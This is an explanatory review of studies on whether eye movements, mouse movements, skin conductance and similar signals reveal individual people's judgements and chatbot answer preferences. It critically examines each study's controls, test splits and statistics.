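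## Can eye movements reveal how one person judges a scene?

People often have trouble putting their own taste into words. With an eye tracker they don't have to, because it records where they look while they judge something. Werner and colleagues tested whether this record can supply the personal context that pooled ratings lack, an approach they call POV (point of view) learning. They published the study in 2024 and revised it in June 2025.

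They define the task with a formula, which in words is:

predicted answer = the answer y for which f(stimulus, individual signal, y) is highest

The stimulus is what a person is judging. The individual signal is data about that person, which can be a record of their eye movements, a participant ID, or both. The trained model f scores each possible answer, and the individual signal lets it predict "yes" for one person and "no" for another.

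### Judging captioned pictures

The team chose 153 pictures from Visual Genome, a public collection with labels for objects and the relations between them. They ranked the objects in each picture by how many other objects each was connected to, and used the ranking to select up to three short descriptions as a caption. Participants looked at each picture and its caption, then answered the question "Are the central objects in the image mentioned in the caption?" with yes, no or unclear.

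The 109 participants were mainly university students and staff, with an average age of 25. Werner and colleagues explain in the 2024 version that they split the participants into three groups of 35 to 37 so that nobody had to judge more than 53 pictures. A session took about eight minutes. The study produced 5,400 sequences of fixations (short pauses of the eyes on one spot), averaging 27 fixations each. Participants answered "yes" in 67.4% of cases, "no" in 20.1% and "unclear" in 12.5%.

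People can reasonably disagree about which objects in a picture are central. One person might include the wall behind a zebra, while another includes only the zebra. The researchers don't report how often participants disagreed about the same picture, so it is hard to know how much individual judgement there was to predict.

### How the models use eye movements

The simplest gaze model is an LSTM, a network that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Its input is the list of things a participant looked at, in order, such as the wall in the picture and then the word "wall" in the caption. The list uses 837 labels and omits how long each fixation lasted. The researchers can also attach a participant ID to every item, as a short string of numbers that the network learns for each person.

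A second model, a transformer, receives the picture and caption instead. Two existing networks convert these into numerical descriptions, BERT for the caption and ResNet-50 for the picture. The transformer receives the participant ID only once, alongside the summary it uses to predict the answer. An ensemble combines the LSTM and the transformer by training them together and averaging their predictions.

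The last model, the perception-guided transformer, builds gaze into the transformer itself. In any transformer, each word or image region draws on the others in proportions called attention weights. The model scores every pair, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. Werner and colleagues add a bonus to the scores of pairs that a participant looked at one after the other.

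For example, one participant looked at the wall in the picture, the word "wall", the word "rock", and the word "wall" again. (This leaves out a duplicate entry from the recording software.) A transition matrix counts the moves from each row to each column:

| From | To the pictured wall | To "wall" | To "rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured wall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "wall" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "rock" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

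The researchers add the matrix to its mirror image, so that the direction of a move no longer matters. The row for "wall" becomes 1, 0, 2. They then multiply the new matrix by a number λ and add the result to the attention scores.

Suppose the word "wall" would otherwise draw equally on all three items. If λ is 1, the weights become 24% for the pictured wall, 9% for "wall" itself and 67% for "rock". If λ is 5, "rock" gets over 99%. The team tuned λ by hand to 500, so each item the participant looked at draws almost entirely on the item they most often looked at just before or after it. The model's own scores then matter only for ties and for items the participant never looked at.

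### What did the models predict?

The table gives the results for all three answers. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of it that were right with the share of real cases that the model found. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the three answers. A model that always predicts "yes" has a respectable accuracy but a low F1, because it never finds a "no" or an "unclear".

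| Model | Information used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | None | 0.6715 | 0.2678 |
| LSTM | Gaze | 0.6944 | 0.3849 |
| LSTM | Gaze, participant ID | 0.7466 | 0.4849 |
| Transformer | Picture and caption | 0.7189 | 0.5146 |
| Transformer | Picture and caption, participant ID | 0.7238 | 0.5240 |
| Ensemble | Gaze, picture and caption | 0.7271 | 0.4956 |
| Ensemble | Gaze, picture and caption, participant ID | 0.7728 | 0.5628 |
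| Perception-guided transformer | Gaze, picture and caption, participant ID | 0.7761 | 0.5294 |

Werner and colleagues conclude that gaze improves individual alignment. In their discussion, they attribute an accuracy of 0.7466 to the fixation sequence alone, compared with 0.7238 for the transformer, but both models also had the participant ID. Without it, the gaze model's accuracy was 0.6944, only 2.3 percentage points better than always guessing "yes" and worse than the transformer's 0.7189.

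The ensemble without participant IDs, which appears only in the 2024 version, is the most informative row in the table. Adding gaze to the picture and caption raised accuracy by 0.8 points, about five more correct predictions in the whole test, but lowered F1. When the researchers left out the "unclear" cases, adding gaze slightly lowered both measures.

With participant IDs, the ensemble beat the transformer by 4.9 points, possibly because a gaze path is more informative when it can be linked to a particular person. Reading a caption twice might be a sign of doubt, for example, but not in someone who always does it.

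The advantage could also come from the ID itself. Some people say "yes" more readily than others or hardly ever answer "unclear", and a model can learn this from a person's other answers without eye-tracking data. Adding the ID improved the LSTM's accuracy by 5.2 points and the transformer's by only 0.5, possibly because the LSTM's ID was attached to every item in the sequence. Averaging two models also tends to improve predictions, even when neither has extra information.

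A suitable control would be an ensemble with the same structure and IDs, but with gaze data from another participant who saw the same picture. Werner and colleagues report neither this control nor an ensemble without gaze data.

### Problems with the test

The "gaze only" input also contains part of the content. If a sequence includes the pictured zebra but never the word "zebra", the caption may not mention a zebra, which is almost the answer to the question. The LSTM could learn this without learning anything about the participant.

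The researchers also assigned judgements to the training and test sets at random. About 35 people judged each picture, so for a typical test judgement, the training data contained around 28 other people's answers to the same picture. A model that could identify the picture could learn the usual answer to it. The researchers compared their models only with always guessing "yes", and not with the obvious baseline of predicting each picture's most common answer from other participants.

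*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports separate results for new participants, new texts, and cases where both are new. Without a similar division, the POV results don't show whether the method would work for a person or picture that was not in its training data.

The test set was also small. A tenth of 5,400 is 540, though the published accuracies fit counts out of 612. If the test set had 612 items, the ensemble's 4.9-point advantage amounts to 30 judgements, and the perception-guided transformer beat the ensemble by two judgements. A gap of 30 is probably too large to be explained by chance in which items were selected for the test. However, the researchers report only one result for each model, so the accuracies might change by an unknown amount if the models were retrained. They also trained the three basic models with settings chosen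 to suit the ensemble, which may have disadvantaged the other two.

The same arithmetic suggests that the LSTM never correctly predicted "unclear", because its accuracies with and without those cases work out to the same number of correct answers. The gaze model therefore seems to have missed participants' uncertainty, which is part of their point of view.

Better controls would not remove two limits of this experiment. The researchers recorded each participant's gaze on the same item they were about to judge. A system that works this way needs an eye tracker running while the user looks, and it makes its prediction at about the time it could simply ask the user. It can't predict a reaction to something the person hasn't seen. The gaze path may also be a result of the judgement. A participant who can't find the zebra in the caption may go back to look for it, so the path would show that they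 were already leaning towards "no".

The other limit is the question itself, because whether a caption mentions the central objects depends a little on opinion but hardly on anyone's values. Predicting the answer accurately from gaze doesn't show that gaze would reveal what a person wants from an AI system, or which of two responses they would prefer.

### Earlier language models on the same task

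Werner and colleagues also gave the task to two general-purpose models that can read images, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. They described the fixation sequence in the prompt and did not train the models further.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4 accuracy | Pixtral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 0.6568 | 0.6454 |
| With the person's fixations | 0.6732 | 0.6535 |
| With fixations and one earlier judgement by that person | 0.6584 | 0.4460 |

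Always guessing "yes" scores 0.6715, and only GPT-4 given fixations beat that, by one judgement. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 given two earlier judgements scored 0.6683. The researchers took this as a sign that such models struggle with individual alignment. But the comparison favoured their own models, because these had trained on thousands of the same participants' answers and could learn that two-thirds were "yes". Both language models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

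### A better-controlled test on street scenes

The closest later experiment is in *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (Che, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the eye movements of 96 people as they looked at street photographs for seven seconds each. Participants then rated how wealthy, safe and boring each place looked on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to low, neutral and high. Five people rated each of the 2,248 photographs, and they disagreed a good deal. These ratings are closer to personal judgements than answers to the caption question are.

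The team put all the data on each photograph in either the training set or the test set, so a model couldn't learn a test photograph's usual rating from other people's answers. They trained every model five times. The table shows average F1 in per cent, where guessing would score about 33. The last row shows how much raters agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Information used | Wealthy | Safe | Boring |
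|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 40.1 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Image only | 56.3 | 49.1 | 44.8 |
| Image and gaze | 58.1 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Image and gaze, with the gaze measurements set to zero | 56.7 | 50.1 | 44.5 |
| *Agreement between raters* | *0.50* | *0.37* | *0.17* |

Adding gaze data improved results by 0.7 to 1.8 points over the image alone, and by 0.4 to 1.4 points over the version whose gaze measurements were set to zero. That version still received the parts of the image in the order the person had looked at them, so it kept some gaze information. The gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, but they appear for all three ratings. This is better evidence than the caption study provides that gaze helps, and it suggests that gaze helps only a little.

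How much gaze helped also depended on how well the model processed the image. When Che and colleagues replaced the image with labels for 19 kinds of object, such as road, sky and vegetation, adding gaze improved F1 by up to 5.6 points. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from directing a weak model to the parts of a scene that matter, which a strong image model needs less.

With the strong image model, adding gaze data helped most for wealth, on which raters agreed most, and least for boredom, on which they agreed least. If gaze mainly captured individual points of view, it should have helped most where people disagreed most. The result instead fits the idea that gaze gives the model information about what most viewers respond to. Boredom ratings may also be noisier, in which case no signal could predict them well. The study can't test this because no one was asked to rate the same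 photograph twice.

The experiment didn't test whether gaze data adds anything beyond knowing how a person usually rates. The same people appeared in the training and test data, but none of the models had a participant ID. Adding one to the image model would have allowed this comparison, which would matter to a developer because an ID is easy to record.

### How personal is the way someone looks?

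Gaze can reveal a point of view only if people look at things differently and those differences last from one scene to the next. *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions* (Kollenda, Reher and de Haas, 2025) provides good evidence for both. Thirty people, mostly German students, viewed 100 everyday scenes for three seconds each and described what they had seen after each one.

The researchers measured how long each person looked at each object, then calculated how much each pair of people differed. Pairs who differed more on half of the scenes also tended to differ more on the other half (a correlation of 0.72). The share of viewing time spent on written text was more than four times as large for some people as for others, and those who looked at text more also mentioned it more.

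They then used gaze on one half of the scenes to work out who had described the other half. Each person had one profile of how much their gaze differed from everyone else's, and another of how much the nouns in their descriptions differed. Given two people, a program matched the gaze profiles to the description profiles correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This partly answers the objection that gaze predicts only reactions to the item on the screen. In this study, how people looked at some scenes carried information about what they would say about other scenes. But people's own earlier descriptions worked far better than gaze, identifying the right person 97% of the time. If a developer already has samples of someone's writing, eye tracking may add little.

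The link also held only for nouns. People with similar gaze didn't use similar verbs or adjectives, even though people differed consistently in those too. Gaze predicted which things someone would mention, but not the adjectives they would use, where an opinion of the scene would be more likely to appear. Kollenda and colleagues note that their measure, time spent on objects, suits nouns best, so a different measure of gaze might do better.

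However, a gaze path depends mostly on the picture. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) describes a model that predicts where people will look next, with or without the viewer's identity as an input. Identity accounted for about 5% of the model's total information gain. The effect was stronger for scenes that people could plausibly explore in several ways than for scenes with one dominant object.

Shared habits can also create a correlation between what people look at and what they describe. *Exploring the role of gaze behavior and object detection in scene understanding* (2013) found that people tend to describe the objects that viewers fixate, even when the viewers and the describers are different people. A correlation between gaze and responses therefore shows something personal only if a person's own gaze predicts their response better than someone else's gaze would.

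### Writing descriptions in one person's style

Related research uses gaze to generate text. In *Generating Image Descriptions via Sequential Cross-Modal Alignment Guided by Human Gaze* (2020), a model received the path each speaker's eyes had taken over a picture and produced an average of 4.4 different descriptions per picture. It sometimes included an "uh" for a picture that had made several speakers hesitate. Like the POV models, it needed a new gaze recording for every picture.

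Xue, Le and colleagues removed that requirement in *Personalized Image Descriptions from Attention Sequences*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR. Their system, DEPER, learns a profile of each person from pictures, the person's descriptions of them, and a record of where the person's attention went. During training, it uses the profile to help reconstruct the path of attention, which makes the profile more likely to retain viewing habits. A small adapter then converts the profile into part of the prompt for an existing vision-language model. With the profile, DEPER can describe a new picture in the person's style without a new recording. For a person outside the training data, it can build a profile from five examples.

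The researchers tested DEPER on four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Record of attention | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Localized Narratives | 108 | Mouse | Detailed, spoken while moving the mouse |
| Flickr30k Localized Narratives | 37 | Mouse | Detailed, spoken while moving the mouse |
| Kollenda and colleagues | 30 | Eye tracker | Brief, given after viewing |
| He and colleagues | 5 | Eye tracker | One sentence, spoken while viewing |

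The abstract gives an average improvement of 24% but doesn't name the measure. Elsewhere, the paper gives the average improvement on BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences, as 12% in one place and 62% in another. For CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words, it gives 20% and 28%. DEPER did beat the other systems on every measure for the people it had trained on, so the improvement is real, but its size is unclear.

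Xue and colleagues also trained a version of DEPER on the Flickr30k dataset without any attention data, which helps separate the effect of viewing habits from that of writing style. The baseline is the same vision-language model with a learned code for each person.

| Measure | Baseline | DEPER, descriptions only | DEPER with attention data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.312 |
| CIDEr | 0.498 | 0.770 | 0.789 |
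| Objects named, in order | 0.320 | 0.379 | 0.408 |
| Description matched to the right person | 56.3% | 64.9% | 79.6% |

Without attention data, DEPER achieved 93% of the full system's improvement in CIDEr and about half of its improvement in BLEU-4. Attention data helped most with matching a description to the right person, although some pictures had only two candidates. The dataset from Kollenda and colleagues had many more candidates, and its attention data came from an eye tracker. On that dataset, the full system's descriptions matched the right person only 8.3% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance.

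The Flickr30k result is based on mouse movements that people made to point at things while they talked about them. The traces therefore partly record the description itself, including the order in which the person mentioned things. They can help a model imitate a speaker without showing how that person saw the picture before speaking. To test the claim about perception, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison on the eye-tracking data from Kollenda and colleagues, whose participants looked first and spoke afterwards.

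## Can gaze, mouse movements or bodily reactions show which answer a reader prefers?

To improve a chatbot, a developer needs to know which of two answers a person prefers. Several research groups have looked for signs of that preference in people's eye movements, mouse movements and bodily reactions while they read the answers. Some groups recorded the person who made the choice. Others used a program that predicts how a typical reader's eyes would move, so it can't show how individual readers differ.

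### Why do people look longer at what they choose?

Psychologists explain the link between looking and choosing with the attentional drift-diffusion model. It treats a choice between two options as a running tally of noisy evidence, and the person chooses when the tally for one side reaches a threshold. The value of the option in view counts in full, while the value of the other option counts only in part:

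push towards the option in view = its value − θ × the other option's value

θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower θ means that attention matters more. Suppose the left option is worth 5 to someone, the right option is worth 4, and θ is 0.3. Looking left pushes the tally to the left by 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 units a second. Looking right pushes it to the right by 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. A person who divides their time equally will usually choose the left option. If they spend more than about 60% of the time looking right, they will usually choose the right option, even though they value it less.

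In this model, gaze both reveals a preference and helps form it. The model also implies that a long look isn't always a sign of preference. If both options are unpleasant, their values are negative, and looking at one counts against it.

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) examined the link between gaze and preference in a task much like a rater's. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side. A laboratory eye tracker recorded each person's gaze while they chose an image. They then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

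Participants took 11 seconds on average to choose. They divided their attention about evenly between the images until the last second, when their gaze moved towards the one they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

The researchers trained a classifier on some participants and tested it on others. It predicted 75% of choices using all the gaze measurements and 76% using only the location of the last fixation. The last fixation has little practical value, because the person is about to answer anyway. Without it, accuracy was 68% (95% confidence interval 61–74%). Participants looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. They also returned to the chosen image more often (3.3 times compared with 2.9). These differences are small in any one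 trial but consistent across participants.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think it may be premature to replace explicit choices with gaze, and see more promise in using gaze to measure doubt. Participants' gaze switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "uncertain". A developer could give doubtful choices less weight in training, which would recover some of the information that the choice alone leaves out.

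However, the participants had reported their confidence with a single key press, and the gaze model was built to predict that report. Eye tracking would be worth the trouble if people won't give confidence ratings, or if gaze predicts something the ratings don't, such as whether someone would make the same choice next week. The experiment had no retest, so it can't show whether gaze predicts repeat choices.

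The study also doesn't show how much of the gaze signal is specific to the individual. At least ten people judged each pair of images, so the data could show whether gaze predicts a participant's choice when that participant disagrees with the majority, but the published results don't separate those cases. If gaze predicts choices mainly when nearly everyone likes the same image, it adds little to a pooled model.

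### Reading time measures difficulty as well as interest

Gaze is harder to interpret when people read, because they have to look at words to understand them. How long they look depends on the length and difficulty of the text as well as on their opinion of it.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read chatbot answers. The researchers took 360 prompts, each with two contrasting answers, from OASST1, the first release of the OpenAssistant conversations. They assigned three people to each prompt, and each participant evaluated 30 prompts. Participants read and rated each answer in turn, then picked the one they preferred.

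Readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers and fixated on their words more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Word length doesn't explain them, because the preferred answers had longer words, which take longer to read.

This seems to contradict the image experiment, in which people looked longer at what they chose. One explanation is that a confusing or badly written answer slows readers down. The measures also differ. Preferred answers contained more words, so a reader could spend more time on them in total but less on each word.

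A bigger problem is that the "rejected" labels came from OASST1's volunteers, not from the people whose eyes the researchers recorded. OASST1 uses a voting rule to combine the rankings of at least three volunteers. Its labels matched the participants' own choices in only 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and in one group of three readers they matched in 42%. The team also averaged the gaze data of everyone who had read the same answer. The result therefore shows that readers, on average, slow down slightly on answers that earlier volunteers had rejected.

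Averaging makes sense for finding a general pattern in noisy recordings, but it removes the individual differences that would matter for a personal model. The team also published the raw recordings, so other researchers could compare each reader's gaze with that reader's choices.

The same participants wore electrodes on two fingers to measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common measure of arousal. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for preferred answers and 3.05 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of almost 2. Average skin conductance is therefore not useful for telling which answer was better, though averaging could mask a brief reaction to a particular sentence.

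### Gaze from a model of the average reader

Recording eye movements for thousands of preference pairs would be expensive. For GazeReward, described in *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) instead generated them with existing programs that had learned from recordings of people reading English. These programs predict how long a typical reader would spend on each word of a prompt and its answer. A small network converts the predictions into the numerical form the reward model uses for words. The reward model then trains on the usual comparisons, with the predicted gaze as an extra input.

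The table shows pairwise accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. The figures with gaze are for the best of the three to six versions the team tried on each model.

| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
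| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

Every version with gaze beat the corresponding text-only model on both datasets, so choosing the best version doesn't explain the improvement. But the test sets were small. On OASST1, a gain of 6 points is 25 more correct pairs out of 416.

The improvement can't come from information about the rater, because the program calculates the gaze from the text:

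generated gaze = G(prompt, answer)

G generates the same gaze for an answer no matter who reads it. The generated gaze is identical for a rater who skims and one who checks every claim, and for two raters who disagree. It therefore can't supply hidden context. Everything in it was already present, in some form, in the text the reward model receives.

Predicted reading times can still make learning easier because they may help the model identify the words that matter most to the meaning. Without them, it would have to learn this from few examples, since GazeReward used only about 6,000 training pairs per dataset. The additional network might also help for reasons unrelated to gaze. Researchers could test this by training the model with reading times from a different answer and checking whether the improvement disappears.

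*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes a control of this kind for models that answer questions about images. When the researchers shuffled the fixation records between training examples, accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 55.9% for the correct records, but the similarity between the model's attention and human gaze almost disappeared. The task is very different from judging chatbot answers, but the result shows that we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model has learned anything from the content of gaze data.

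A more recent version of GazeReward raises similar doubts. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, about 3–4 letters to the left and 14–15 to the right in English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The weight of a neighbour falls with distance:

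weight = e^(−distance² / 2σ²)

The reward model learns one σ for the left side and another for the right during training. In the most accurate version on OASST1, σ averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, a position one step to the left gets 46% of the weight of the word in view, and a position four steps to the right gets 51%.

Spreading the reading times raised accuracy on OASST1 to 74.8%, from 69.2% with GazeReward's original method. The original method's accuracy varied by about 5 points between training runs, so part of the benefit is more stable training. The human-like asymmetry mattered less, since the model still reached 74.2% with the same σ on both sides. A fixed shape based on human reading reached 71.5%.

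The largest improvement was on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.2%. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, which doesn't move its eyes across a page, so simulated human reading can't show how this rater formed its opinion. It probably helps by giving the reward model a useful summary of the text.

### Can generated gaze speed up training?

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) tested the next stage, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. They also used generated gaze. One method replaced the ordinary reward model with a GazeReward model, and the other kept it but changed how the system receives its score.

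Normally, an answer gets one score for the whole text, so the system has to work out which words earned it. Galliamov and colleagues divide the score R between the words according to their predicted reading times t:

reward for word i = R × e^(t_i) / (sum of e^t over all words)

If an answer has three words with predicted times of 0, 1 and 2, in the model's units, they receive 9%, 24% and 67% of the score. These shares still add up to R, so this method can't change which answer scores higher, only how much of the score the system assigns to each word.

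| Method | Llama, steps to converge | Llama, final score | Mistral, steps to converge | Mistral, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41 | 1.09 | 53 | 1.21 |
| GazeReward model | 28 | 1.19 | 29 | 1.10 |
| Score divided by reading time | 22 | 1.22 | 31 | 1.16 |

Training with gaze took roughly half to two-thirds as many steps, and final quality was about the same given the variation between runs. With a second reinforcement learning algorithm, training with gaze was about 1.3 times faster. The quality scores came from another reward model that was not used in training, so they measure agreement with a different pooled standard.

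The predicted gaze mostly distinguished content words from the rest. Verbs had an average gaze score of 0.27 and nouns 0.23, compared with 0.04 for words such as "the". This is useful general knowledge about English, but it doesn't describe a particular reader. Human gaze may not be necessary for the speed-up. Galliamov and colleagues mention earlier work that also sped up training by dividing the reward model's score according to the model's own attention, but their published results don't compare the two methods.

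### Does it help to keep readers separate?

Researchers with real recordings can test whether averaging them loses information. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) did this with data from 38 readers and 153 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Grammar isn't a matter of taste in the way that a preferred answer is, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about individual alignment.

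The researchers added a term to DPO's loss:

extra loss = similarity of the model's representations of the two sentences × difference in gaze between them

The term penalises a model that represents two sentences as nearly the same when people read them very differently. It applies only during training, so the finished model needs no eye tracker. The table shows the percentage of new sentences that each version classified correctly.

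| Training | Sentences similar to the training data | Different kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| DPO with the extra term, gaze removed | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| DPO with gaze averaged over readers | 79.8 | 78.2 |
| DPO with gaze from separate readers | 80.2 | 79.3 |

About half of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the extra term that didn't use gaze. The rest required gaze, so this result is better evidence than GazeReward that eye movements themselves contribute something.

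Keeping readers separate helped by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The gain was larger, at 3.3 and 5.7 points, when the researchers used only counts, such as the number of fixations, and not durations. But each participant saw only one sentence from each pair, so every gaze difference compared two different people, and the gains aren't evidence that the model learned how any one person reads. They may come from more varied examples, since the researchers drew 20 such combinations for each pair. Adding generated gaze for another 30 pairs barely changed accuracy.

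### Mouse movements and webcam gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to ordinary chatbot use. It cites research showing that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But mouse movements can be collected from almost anyone on a computer, and many computers have a webcam that can give a rough estimate of where a person is looking.

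The team built a website and recruited crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After calibrating the webcam, each worker chose a topic from Wikipedia and asked at least three questions about it. In the pairwise version, the site showed answers from two of four language models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, side by side. It recorded where the worker's gaze and mouse were about every tenth of a second. Before asking the next question, the worker had to say which answer was better.

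After the researchers removed workers with poor tracking or careless summaries, 59 remained. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 items. Workers compared two answers in 695 of them and judged one answer at a time in the other 641.

Some workers read an answer steadily to the end, some reread parts of it, and some barely read it. Their mouse movements followed their gaze closely in long answers, because they had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, but only loosely in short ones.

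The researchers used these tracks to calculate features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and the furthest point they reached. They gave the features to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often each model predicted the worker's choice on the 695 pairwise items.

| Information used | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the data | 53.0% |
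| Text | ModernBERT, a small language model | 55.5% |
| Text and 50 selected features | ModernBERT | 59.0% |
| All features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features without the mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| 50 selected features | Random forest | 64.2% |

The text models were close to guessing, partly because all four chatbots wrote competent answers on topics the workers didn't know well. Behaviour clearly helped, but the headline figure of 64% is probably too high. The researchers selected the 50 features by training a forest on all the data, including the items they later used for testing, so a feature could be selected because it happened to fit those items. The forest with all features avoids this problem, and its 60.7% is about 5 points better than text alone.

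Workers tended to prefer the answer they had spent longer on and read further into, which agrees with the image experiment. One possible explanation is that people keep reading an answer because they like it. Another is that they decide early and stop reading the other one. Some features also cover the time when the worker was answering the preference question, so they could partly record the mouse movements used to state the preference. A developer wouldn't have those movements in ordinary use. Other features exclude that time, as far as the researchers could estimate it.

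When workers scored a single answer from 1 to 5, their behaviour explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, perhaps because workers used the scale differently from one another and rarely changed their score within a session. Behaviour was better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one (63%). This suggests that it works best for comparisons within one person's session.

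### Did the behavioural data produce better chatbots?

Chang and colleagues then used each model's predictions as labels to train eight small language models, with up to 4 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4.1 mini compared each language model's answers before and after DPO, scoring both from 1 to 10. The figures below are average gains over 300 prompts for each model, with a standard error of about 0.05.

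| Source of the preference labels | Gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Text | 0.12 |
| Behaviour without the mouse | 0.11 |
| Gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
| Behaviour without gaze | 0.35 |

Leaving gaze out gave the best result, although gaze had made the predictions more accurate. The researchers suggest that the forest overfitted to noise in the webcam data. The gains from mouse data grew with answer length, from 0.22 for short answers to 0.39 for medium and 0.43 for long ones. This fits the idea that mouse data is informative mainly when people have to scroll.

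Oddly, the predicted choices worked better than the actual choices they were meant to predict. This is partly because the training methods differed. The forest's predictions came with confidence levels, which the researchers used to give clear preferences more weight, but the workers' choices had no confidence levels. Using behaviour may also have corrected some careless clicks. Either way, a higher score from GPT-4.1 mini doesn't mean that the chatbots came closer to what the individual workers wanted.

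The researchers ran a small check of the AI judge against human ratings. Two workers rated each response from one language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 30 prompts. The check included the version trained with both gaze and mouse data, but not the more successful version without gaze. Workers rated the gaze-and-mouse version 0.38 points higher than the model before DPO. The version trained on text labels did worse than the model before DPO, by 0.05 points in one table and 0.41 in another.

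The AI judge's scores did not match people's judgments of how the two versions compared. On these 30 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's scores showed the same average gain in overall quality for both versions, 0.47. On all 300 prompts, its scores showed a larger gain for this language model from text labels (0.54) than from gaze and mouse data (0.38). The human result is encouraging for behavioural feedback, but it gives little reason to trust the AI judge's ranking of the methods.

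Like the POV Learning models, the forest needs a new recording for every answer it evaluates. A developer could collect these recordings from people already using the chatbot, but would need new ones for every round of training.

### Did the model learn anything about individuals?

Chang and colleagues found that adding the identities of the five most active workers to the forest didn't help. This is a weak test of whether people differ. In a side-by-side comparison, knowing who is judging helps predict the preferred answer only in combination with a feature of the answers, such as their length if that worker likes brevity, and 695 items offer few examples of such combinations to learn from.

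The forest instead applies the same rules to everyone, but its input is how each person read the answers. One rule might be that a person who reads much further into one answer probably prefers it. If two workers read the same pair of answers differently, the forest can predict different choices for them, which a text-only reward model can't do.

DPO then trained each chatbot on all the workers' predicted preferences together, so this individual information was lost. The finished chatbots had no information about who was using them. IFLLM therefore shows that individual behaviour can supply labels for a model trained on pooled data, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot could use that behaviour to serve each worker better.

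### Brain signals and facial expressions

Researchers used brain recordings as feedback for robots and game-playing programs before they used them for chatbots. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a machine, their brain's electrical activity changes within a fraction of a second. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this change, called an error-related potential, and a learning program can treat it as a sign that its last action was wrong. This works best when each action happens at a definite moment, whereas a chatbot's answer may disappoint a reader gradually, over several paragraphs.

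Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. These changes take several seconds, so fNIRS is better suited to measuring a general reaction than a reaction to a single word. In 2025, researchers used it on people watching robots and game-playing agents. A proposal from January 2026 would train AI models on brain data, but it adds no evidence that brain signals reveal which answer a reader prefers.

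Cameras are a more practical source. At the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) presented work on detecting disagreement from gaze and facial expressions. Disagreement is narrower than preference, because people can dislike an answer they accept as true or value one they disagree with. Even with a reliable detector, the system would still have to find out what the person objected to, perhaps by asking.

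### Which signals carry individual context?

A simple test of whether a signal reflects the individual reader is whether it would change if someone else read the same answer. Generated gaze fails this test because it isn't recorded from the reader. Recorded gaze passes when it comes from the person whose choice the model predicts, but it can lose information about that person when researchers average it across readers or pair it with someone else's choice.

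| Study | Whose behaviour the model or analysis used | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| GazeReward | A simulated average reader's | Other people's pooled preferences |
| Lee and colleagues | A simulated average reader's | Other people's or an AI model's ratings |
| Galliamov and colleagues | A simulated average reader's | The score of another reward model |
| OASST-ETC | The average of those who read each answer | Other people's pooled preferences |
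| Bondar and colleagues | Different readers' for the two sentences | Whether a sentence was grammatical |
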